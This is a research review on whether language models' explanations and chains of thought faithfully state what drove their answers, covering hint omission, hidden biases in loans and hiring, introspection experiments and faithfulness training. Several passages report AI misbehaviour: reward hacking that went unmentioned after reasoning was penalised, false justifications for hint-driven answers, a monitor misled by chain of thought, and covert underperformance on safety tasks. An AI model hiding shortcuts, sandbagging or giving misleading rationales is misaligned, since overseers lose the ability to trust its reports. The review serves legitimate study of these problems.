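Turpin and colleagues (2023) first showed, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that models' explanations can leave out a cue that influenced their answers. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, on multiple-choice reasoning questions with a cue that favoured one answer. In one version the user suggested an answer, and in another every worked example in the prompt had (A) as its answer. When the cue favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for these wrong answers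 and almost never mentioned the cue.

Newer reasoning models write a much longer chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer, so they have more room to mention a hint that influenced them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

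Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. For each answer that a hint had changed, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

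These figures are not reliable evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning openly relied on it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
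| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models mentioned hints most often when using them amounted to cheating, and least often when the hint was an expert's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given before. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who reads chains of thought to catch cheating. But the hint about unauthorised access also told the model to use the information, which probably made the model more likely to mention it.

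Deference may be harder to spot because it can shape the argument itself. A model that reads that a professor favours B might look harder for reasons to choose B, find some, and be persuaded by them. Those reasons would then have contributed to its answer, and the explanation would omit only why the model looked for them. Research by Zaman and Srivastava supports this possibility by showing that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

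### Social factors

When GPT-3.5 chose between two nurses, gender affected its choice but never appeared in its explanations. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations left out a less obvious factor, wealth, in a question about a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements while a rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined because the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, the actions were just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o now often chose the man who had asked for help.

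So the mention of wealth helped produce the cautious answer, probably because developers train models to avoid judgments that could be harmful. On the researchers' scale, the causal effect on GPT-4o's answers was 0.64 for wealth and 0.03 for the men's tasks, yet the explanations always cited the tasks and never the wealth.

GPT-3.5 showed a plainer bias on the same question. It was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one, and it never gave income as a reason. Yet GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score across the test's 30 questions, at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the example shows that a model can score well overall and still make the omissions people would mind most.

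*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gender and race biases of 6% to 12% in hiring. The researchers had to decide in advance which biases to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. A language model reads a few applications, suggests factors that might matter, and writes two versions of many applications that differ in one of those factors. The model being tested then decides on both versions. The program flags a factor if changing it shifts decisions significantly and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

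Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found that each was influenced by factors missing from its explanations. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race and ethnicity effects all favoured minorities. Most auditors would not have thought to check some of the other factors. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

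In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Each explanation would seem reasonable on its own. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

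One pair is weak evidence, because the researchers ran each version only once and some decisions would have changed by chance. The pattern over thousands of applications is much stronger. But an effect of 3.7 points means that religion probably made no difference to the decision for most applicants, so a list of the main factors in their cases was accurate without it. A bank could therefore give nearly every applicant an accurate list of reasons and still discriminate by religion.

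xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was unusually willing to discuss applicants' backgrounds. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. When assessing loans, though, it sometimes noted an applicant's heritage only to call it irrelevant. The program counts such a denial as a disclosure. If the factor did affect the decision, a denial would mislead the applicant more than silence.

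### Factors the task calls for

Mayne and colleagues examined "highly misleading" explanations, those that left every predictor wrong, and calculated how much more common they were when a given factor differed between the two cases. They found a different pattern from the earlier results, which might suggest that models mainly hide what would embarrass them or their developers.

One task was to predict from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Highly misleading explanations were roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as common when education differed, and about 1.3 times as common when occupation differed. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. In a breast cancer task, the largest increase came from a difference in whether the patient had received radiation therapy, which made such explanations 1.83 times as common. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the problem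 was mostly the models' difficulty in describing how they used relevant factors, not an attempt to hide social bias.

That conclusion fits their tasks, but it doesn't contradict the findings on hiring and loans. Sex and race help predict someone's income in 1994, so a model has little reason to avoid mentioning them in a statistical guess, whereas a loan officer who cited them would be admitting to discrimination. The tests also measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues look for any consistent influence that a model leaves out, while Mayne and colleagues look for explanations that lead observers to the wrong prediction. If observers already expect sex to affect an income estimate, they may predict correctly even when the explanation omits it.

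Matton and colleagues also found a serious omission of a fact that would not have been embarrassing to mention. A medical exam question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food, and asked for the best long-term treatment. The fact that most influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, with an effect of 0.32, was that she was alert and oriented on arrival, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor using these explanations to check the answer would have focused on facts that had much less influence on it.

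### Principles that fail on the next case

Some explanations add a false claim. In one highly misleading case, GPT-5.2 explained its answer to a dilemma by appealing to a principle of avoiding active measures, then broke that principle when the victims' sexes were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, though that's less likely when two models from different companies behave alike. If the victims' sex decided both cases, the principle didn't explain either of them. It also misled readers more than a plain list of factors would have, because a list describes one decision, whereas a principle also implies how the model would decide every other case it covers.

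Highly misleading explanations made up 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations, 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 7.7% of GPT-5.2's.

### Textbook accounts

In all these cases, researchers inferred the omission from the model's answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out only that the total ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

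When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method gives the right total, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums during training.

The shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings made much the same mistake when they gave the reason that people normally give. The school method describes the model's calculation when the model writes out each step and uses the intermediate results to reach its answer, but it does not reliably describe what happened before the model wrote its first word.

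### Silence caused by training

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning something it used to mention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a Google post by Dragan and Popa (October 2026), describes a case from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task properly, and Google had accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning.

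Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. **The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.** If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

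In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Anyone who judged the penalised run by its chains of thought would have thought the problem was shrinking. Penalising a model for admitting to something may therefore reduce the admissions without reducing the behaviour. Google avoids using its reasoning monitors as a training signal for this reason, according to a passage from its report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

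Training can also lead models to leave influences out of their explanations even when it does not penalise the reasoning. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hints, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time and often gave a false justification for the wrong answer. The reward depended only on the answer, so an honest chain of thought earned nothing extra.

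A false justification may do more harm than saying nothing. Exame reports a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have made violations look acceptable, but OpenAI has not said why the checks got worse or how many records they covered. In other experiments, reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

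### Not knowing and not telling

A model may leave out a factor because it has no usable information about that factor's influence, or it may have the information and still omit it. The incomplete list is the same in both cases, but asking the model to be more honest can only help in the second.

The addition case looks like an error of knowledge, because a model has no reason to hide how it adds. The omission of the patient's mental state is probably one too. Google's training run is the best evidence for an error of candour. The model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts at the start, so it could report them, and the penalty made it do so less often. But this doesn't show that the model intended to conceal anything, since the training may only have made certain words less likely.

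Young found that references to the hint were far more common in models' reasoning than in their final answers. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it. That is possible, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A keyword search also can't show whether a model recognised that the hint had influenced it. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the final answer may learn nothing about a hint that a developer could find in the reasoning.

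Social bias is the hardest case to classify. Arcuschin and colleagues note that, according to earlier work by Karvonen and Marks, a model's internal representations of demographic traits help cause such biases. So models have information about applicants' race and gender, but they may not have information about whether those traits changed their decisions. An employer, similarly, can know a candidate's race without realizing that it influenced the hiring decision. A model would be withholding something only if it had information about that influence, and a test that compares decisions with explanations can't show whether it does.

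If lack of candour were the main problem, models should omit embarrassing factors more often than harmless ones. The evidence from this indirect test is mixed. Models were fairly open about using stolen answers, and they failed to mention harmless factors such as a formal tone or a patient's alertness. But GPT-4.1 hardly ever mentioned a racial cue that Grok discussed freely, which suggests that training affects which factors models disclose. Models' lack of knowledge about their own decisions could explain many of the omissions, but these experiments can't show what percentage.

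The same uncertainty affects the newest models. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found the model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, and that its chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to underperform.

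## Do models know their own reasons better than an observer does?

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant has too much debt. It may have produced that explanation from general knowledge of what worries lenders, as an outside observer would. Such a guess will usually be right, but it will fail when the model has an unusual bias, as when QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish. An auditor most needs the model's own account in those cases, because she could guess the ordinary reasons herself.

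### Guessing, remembering and looking

A developer might train a model to prefer flats with low ceilings. If the model guessed at its reasons from what people usually prefer, it would be wrong. But training may also have taught it the fact that it likes low ceilings, which it can repeat without examining how it chooses. That report would be correct until further training changed the preference but not the stored fact. Alternatively, the model may have some access to its own computation, so that the factors that determine its choices also determine its report. Only with such access would a change in its reasons reliably change what it says about them.

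Researchers use the term privileged access for information that a system has about itself and an outside observer lacks. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a strict test, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that fails this test to someone who correctly reports having a fever, but only after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read.

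*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. Much of the evidence is not about the reasons for a decision.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked, for example, what the second character of a model's answer would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out the answer or any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on correct answers about itself, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. They then did the reverse, and tested all the models on new kinds of task:

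| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one being more capable. More training data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

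Facts the model had stored about itself do not explain the result well. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had given it new facts about itself.

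Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, computing the answer they would give and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also limit what the result shows about explanations, because a model that simulates itself can learn that it would refuse a loan without learning why. It could find out why by simulating its decision on altered applications, but models are poor at finding the smallest change that reverses their own answers, which suggests that they rarely manage this.

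One of the experiments came closer to testing whether models know the reasons for their decisions. It trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting what would influence it.

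### Near-twins and temperatures

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) also point out that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. If the same general tendencies shape a model's behaviour and its answers about itself, it will predict that behaviour better than a dissimilar model can, even without any access to its own workings. A fairer test would compare the model with a nearly identical one.

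They therefore tested 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. For pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, they measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than a near-twin's probabilities, but they did not. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities was weak, at no more than 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word, had the same outcome, even with nonsense text, where no correct answer could guide both measurements.

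This is a good reason to doubt that self-knowledge explains the whole gap that Binder and colleagues found. It doesn't refute them, because their models succeeded only after being trained to predict their own behavior, and Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't give their models that training.

The experiments on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, are weaker evidence. Earlier research had reported that models could judge their own temperature from a sentence they had just written. When Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting. When asked for a "factual" sentence, they reported a low one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than another model's guess from the same text. But the software applies the temperature after the network has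 computed its probabilities, so there may be nothing inside the network to report. The result shows that a plausible inference can easily be mistaken for introspection, but it provides little evidence about whether models have access to earlier steps in the computation.

### Reports about internal states

Other experiments ask models about their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of actions into two groups according to a model's activations, then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

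Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated this with a simple classifier given only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. The classifier did at least as well as the model, so a model could have succeeded by using what the sentences in each group had in common. When the researchers made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. Their classifiers also matched the results of a study in which models seemed to report how strongly they held conflicting beliefs.

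Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed such clues from a related test of whether models can control their activations. Four models had to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence for 50 turns, without being told that the score came from their activations. None could reliably maximise the score.

### Injecting a concept

An experimenter can rule out clues in the text by changing the model's activations instead of the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. To isolate the concept of bread, for instance, he would record Claude's activations when someone asks about bread and subtract the average for other words. He then added a pattern like this to Claude's activations while it answered whether it detected an injected thought.

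At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It often reported the injection at the start of its answer, before the concept had affected any text it could have used to infer the injection. Injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions. When the prompt only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, its answers suggested awareness of the concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

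Singh and colleagues accept that this experiment requires privileged access, but they question what the models detect. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations untouched but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injections too. When the possible answers included a manipulated prompt, Llama still tended to answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

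They could not test Claude, because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often report an injected word and still copy out the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply confuse the word with the text. But a general alarm is a reasonable explanation for the open models' behavior. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models can detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

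### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some features in the later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later ones, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms.

The ability appears only after the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text. Before then, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Later training may also hide some of it. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Even then, the model detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. A model's denial that it notices anything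 is therefore weak evidence that it has no information to report.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of identifying which of ten words in a prompt carried the injection. Three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, were right 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. One small group of components affected whether a model reported a change, and another helped select the position. The models therefore had information about whether there was a disturbance and where it was. Zou and colleagues consider this a form of introspection, even if it amounts to detecting an anomaly.

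That dispute matters less to someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan. An injected concept disturbs the model's normal processing, but a model that has learned to rely on postcodes is working normally when it does so, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would not detect that reliance.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to decisions. The researcher wrote an unsuitable word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If the researcher had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that answer, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. So Claude drew on its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word. But the reasons it invented were still false, much like the reasons people gave for preferring a face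 they had rejected.

### Explaining one's own decisions

The swap test of Mayne and colleagues deals directly with reasons. They had already measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers in similar cases. They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model explains itself only from general knowledge, a capable stranger's explanation should work equally well. These are the shares of the possible gain in accuracy that each kind of explanation delivered:

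| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some advantages differ slightly from the gap between the columns because of rounding.)

The advantage is consistent and larger than chance would explain, but it is small. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the model's own. The difference in raw accuracy is even smaller. If observers are right 72.5% of the time without an explanation, as they were for GPT-5.2, an advantage of 4.3 points means about 12 more correct predictions in every 1,000.

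Even this margin may not come entirely from privileged access. Most of the models had reasoned in writing before answering, and their explanations could draw on that reasoning, which the substitute models never saw. Gemma 3 models do not reason this way, and they had the smallest advantage. Some explanations also came before the answer and may have shaped it. Every substitute came from a different model family, so a closely related model's explanation might have done just as well.

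However, an average may hide larger advantages in unusual cases. Two competent models that give a patient the same diagnosis probably do so for similar reasons, and if so, the other model's explanation is right as well. The test would be more informative if it focused on decisions that the two models made for different reasons.

### When preferences become unusual

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, created such a situation by training Qwen 3 models on the choices of characters with randomly weighted preferences, the method that Plunkett and colleagues had used on GPT-4o. Before this training, all but the smallest model described their own preference weights better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Models of every size learned the random preferences well, but only the largest, with 32 billion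 parameters, began to regain its original accuracy in describing them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

The researchers examined two stages in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model:

| | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with planted preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with actual choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

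At the early stage, the model had acquired unusual preferences but mostly could not describe them. A developer who checked only its choices would have concluded that it was well trained. Its reports at that stage were more accurate when it could reason in writing first, though the researchers checked this in only one training run.

To test whether the accurate reports shared a cause with the choices, Atkinson and colleagues taught both versions of the model the preferences of new characters. They measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both tasks relied most on the same layer in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones, choosing relied most on a layer 11 steps later than reporting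 did.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of its reasons can come from the same source as its decisions, rather than from a guess or a separately stored description. But the models gave their reports in fresh sessions, not while making choices. They were drawing on general preferences and did not have to observe how they had reached a particular decision. The similarity scores of the accurate and inaccurate models also overlapped, so a low score for one model would not show that its reports were wrong.

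## Can models be trained to explain themselves more faithfully?

For most tasks, developers can train a language model on answers known to be good. But nobody knows a model's true reasons, so to train it to explain them, researchers need a measurable substitute. They have tried four: preferences they planted in the model, the effects of changing the input, an observer's success in predicting the model's answers, and measurements of the model's internal activity. Each has produced large gains on at least some tests, but a model trained on one of these substitutes may learn to score well on it without reporting anything about itself.

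### Practising on planted preferences

Plunkett and colleagues had already trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of Macbeth and 99 other characters. Because they knew the weights behind every choice, they could then train the models to report them. They gave each model 50 examples, one for each of 50 characters. Each example asked how heavily the model was weighing five attributes and gave the planted weights as the answer. The researchers then asked about the other 50 characters, swapped the two halves, repeated the procedure and averaged the results.

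They also tested 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, this time after training on reports for all 100 original characters. These are the correlations between reported and revealed weights:

| | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, other characters | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody planted | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

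Fifty examples is very few, which suggests that the training mostly drew on an ability the models already had. The second row matters more in practice, because a bank would buy a model whose preferences nobody had planted. When GPT-4o chose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, it relied on what it already assumed about his tastes. The training examples contained only random weights, so they can't have taught it what he likes.

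Training may instead have taught the model how to use the scale. A model that prefers quiet flats might report +80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80. Learning to get the sign right would raise the correlation considerably without improving the model's self-knowledge.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. The models might only be repeating stored facts about their preferences, a possibility that Singh and colleagues also raise. Every test involved choosing between two options with five attributes, so there is no evidence yet that this training would help a model explain a diagnosis.

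Atkinson and colleagues made a model's reports about its preferences more accurate without training it on examples of such reports. Qwen3 14B has 40 layers, and when training could change all of them, the model learned the planted preferences but could not describe them accurately. When the researchers restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that the parts of the model that put preferences into words can use only what earlier layers have stored.

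### Rewarding the right mentions

Researchers don't have to plant anything to find out whether a word changed a model's answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* turns the word-insertion test into a reward. The insertion can be a word or a hint, and the reward for the model's explanation of its new answer is

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise r = 0

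The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the insertions change the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets an average reward of 0.5.

When the inserted words were chosen at random, training raised the correlation between a word's influence and whether the model mentioned it from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. If the trained models mentioned half of the inserted words, they were right to mention or omit a word in 77% and 70% of cases, respectively.

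The same researchers also tried simpler training, in which the models answered yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. The models learned this about equally well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But when asked to explain their decisions, they still didn't say that the inserted words had influenced them, and often wrote that the words had no effect. **A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to include it in its explanations.** An auditor who suspects a particular factor might learn more by asking such a model directly about that factor than by asking for its reasons.

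The reward also made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Shortening helps earn the reward because a short explanation has less room for a wrong mention, but it gives the reader less context. The researchers also checked for copying from the question, which would be a cruder way to earn the reward, and found no significant increase.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses occlusion to find the word whose removal most reduces a model's confidence in its answer, then trains the model to name that word. The researchers used two older models, Tulu 2 7B and 13B, and about 50,000 examples for each task. When the smaller model judged whether a tweet was positive or negative and named the most important word, blacking out that word changed its answer 12% of the time before training and 30% after.

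That is still low, but even the words chosen by occlusion changed the answer only 34% of the time, presumably because many tweets contain more than one clue. The model had learned to reproduce most of what occlusion finds, probably including its failure to detect redundant reasons. The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness in general, because blacking out words supplied both the training answers and the test. The gains were also uneven, and the smaller model's score fell from 25% to 20% when it sorted news stories by topic.

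### Helping an observer predict

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the chain of thought itself. They added a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, to a two-choice question and let the model reason and answer. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to be open about the cue, up to ten times, until the prediction was right. The training then made the model more likely to produce the successful rewrite and less likely to produce the original reasoning.

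The method does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, reasoning that eating a doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes but was deferring to her opinion.

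The researchers measure how well the observer spots influence with

score = √(share of influenced answers it catches × share of other answers it correctly clears)

For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. In the set about whether one statement follows from another, the observer caught 87% of the influenced answers, up from 12%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well than training. With the best of several prompts, one of which described the test, Qwen3 235B scored 25 points lower than the trained version.

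Gains were much smaller when the observer had to predict answers to related questions without cues, such as the same question about a different mixture of substances. The observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning was more informative. The small gain is disappointing because these questions are closer to what a loan applicant wants to know. Training a model to report that it followed a professor seems far easier than training it to explain its ordinary judgment.

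Training the chain of thought is also risky. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made a model mention fewer of its shortcuts, and Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train leading models directly on their reasoning, since this could encourage deception. Hase and Potts train towards disclosure instead. But their observer has access only to the text, so the doughnut reasoning would help it predict the model's answer whether or not the model had ever considered answering yes.

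### Measurements from inside the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took some of their training answers from experiments on the computation itself. In one task, Qwen3 8B completes the sentence "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, for example to Italy. They then train a copy of the model to predict the result. In another task, the copy predicts what happens to an answer when the researchers remove a hint from the question. These are the shares of predictions that were exactly right:

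| Model making the predictions about Qwen3 8B | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although about half of the answers changed. Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access.

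Their other task makes that less certain. Models described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77, while the unrelated Qwen3 8B scored 70. Being similar to the model being explained seems to be enough. Training a model to explain itself still takes less data. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the test, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

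A model can report an internal state correctly without the report depending on that state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B to report how active one of its neurons was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely followed the neuron's natural activity. The researchers then set the neuron to arbitrary values as the model read. For neurons in late layers, the reports generally did not reflect these values, except at the end of the text. The model had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals, much as someone might estimate the temperature outside from the date, which the researchers call causal bypass.

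Their remedy is to make the estimate useless during part of the training. They replace the neuron's activity with a random value and require the model to report that value. The training minimises

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (drift)

where w sets the balance between the two kinds of example, and drift is how far the model's ordinary predictions have moved from those of the original. This fixed most of the problem without making reports of natural activity less accurate. The advantage was greater on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where estimates from context were presumably less reliable. Neurons in late layers remained difficult, perhaps because too few layers come after them to carry the information into the report.

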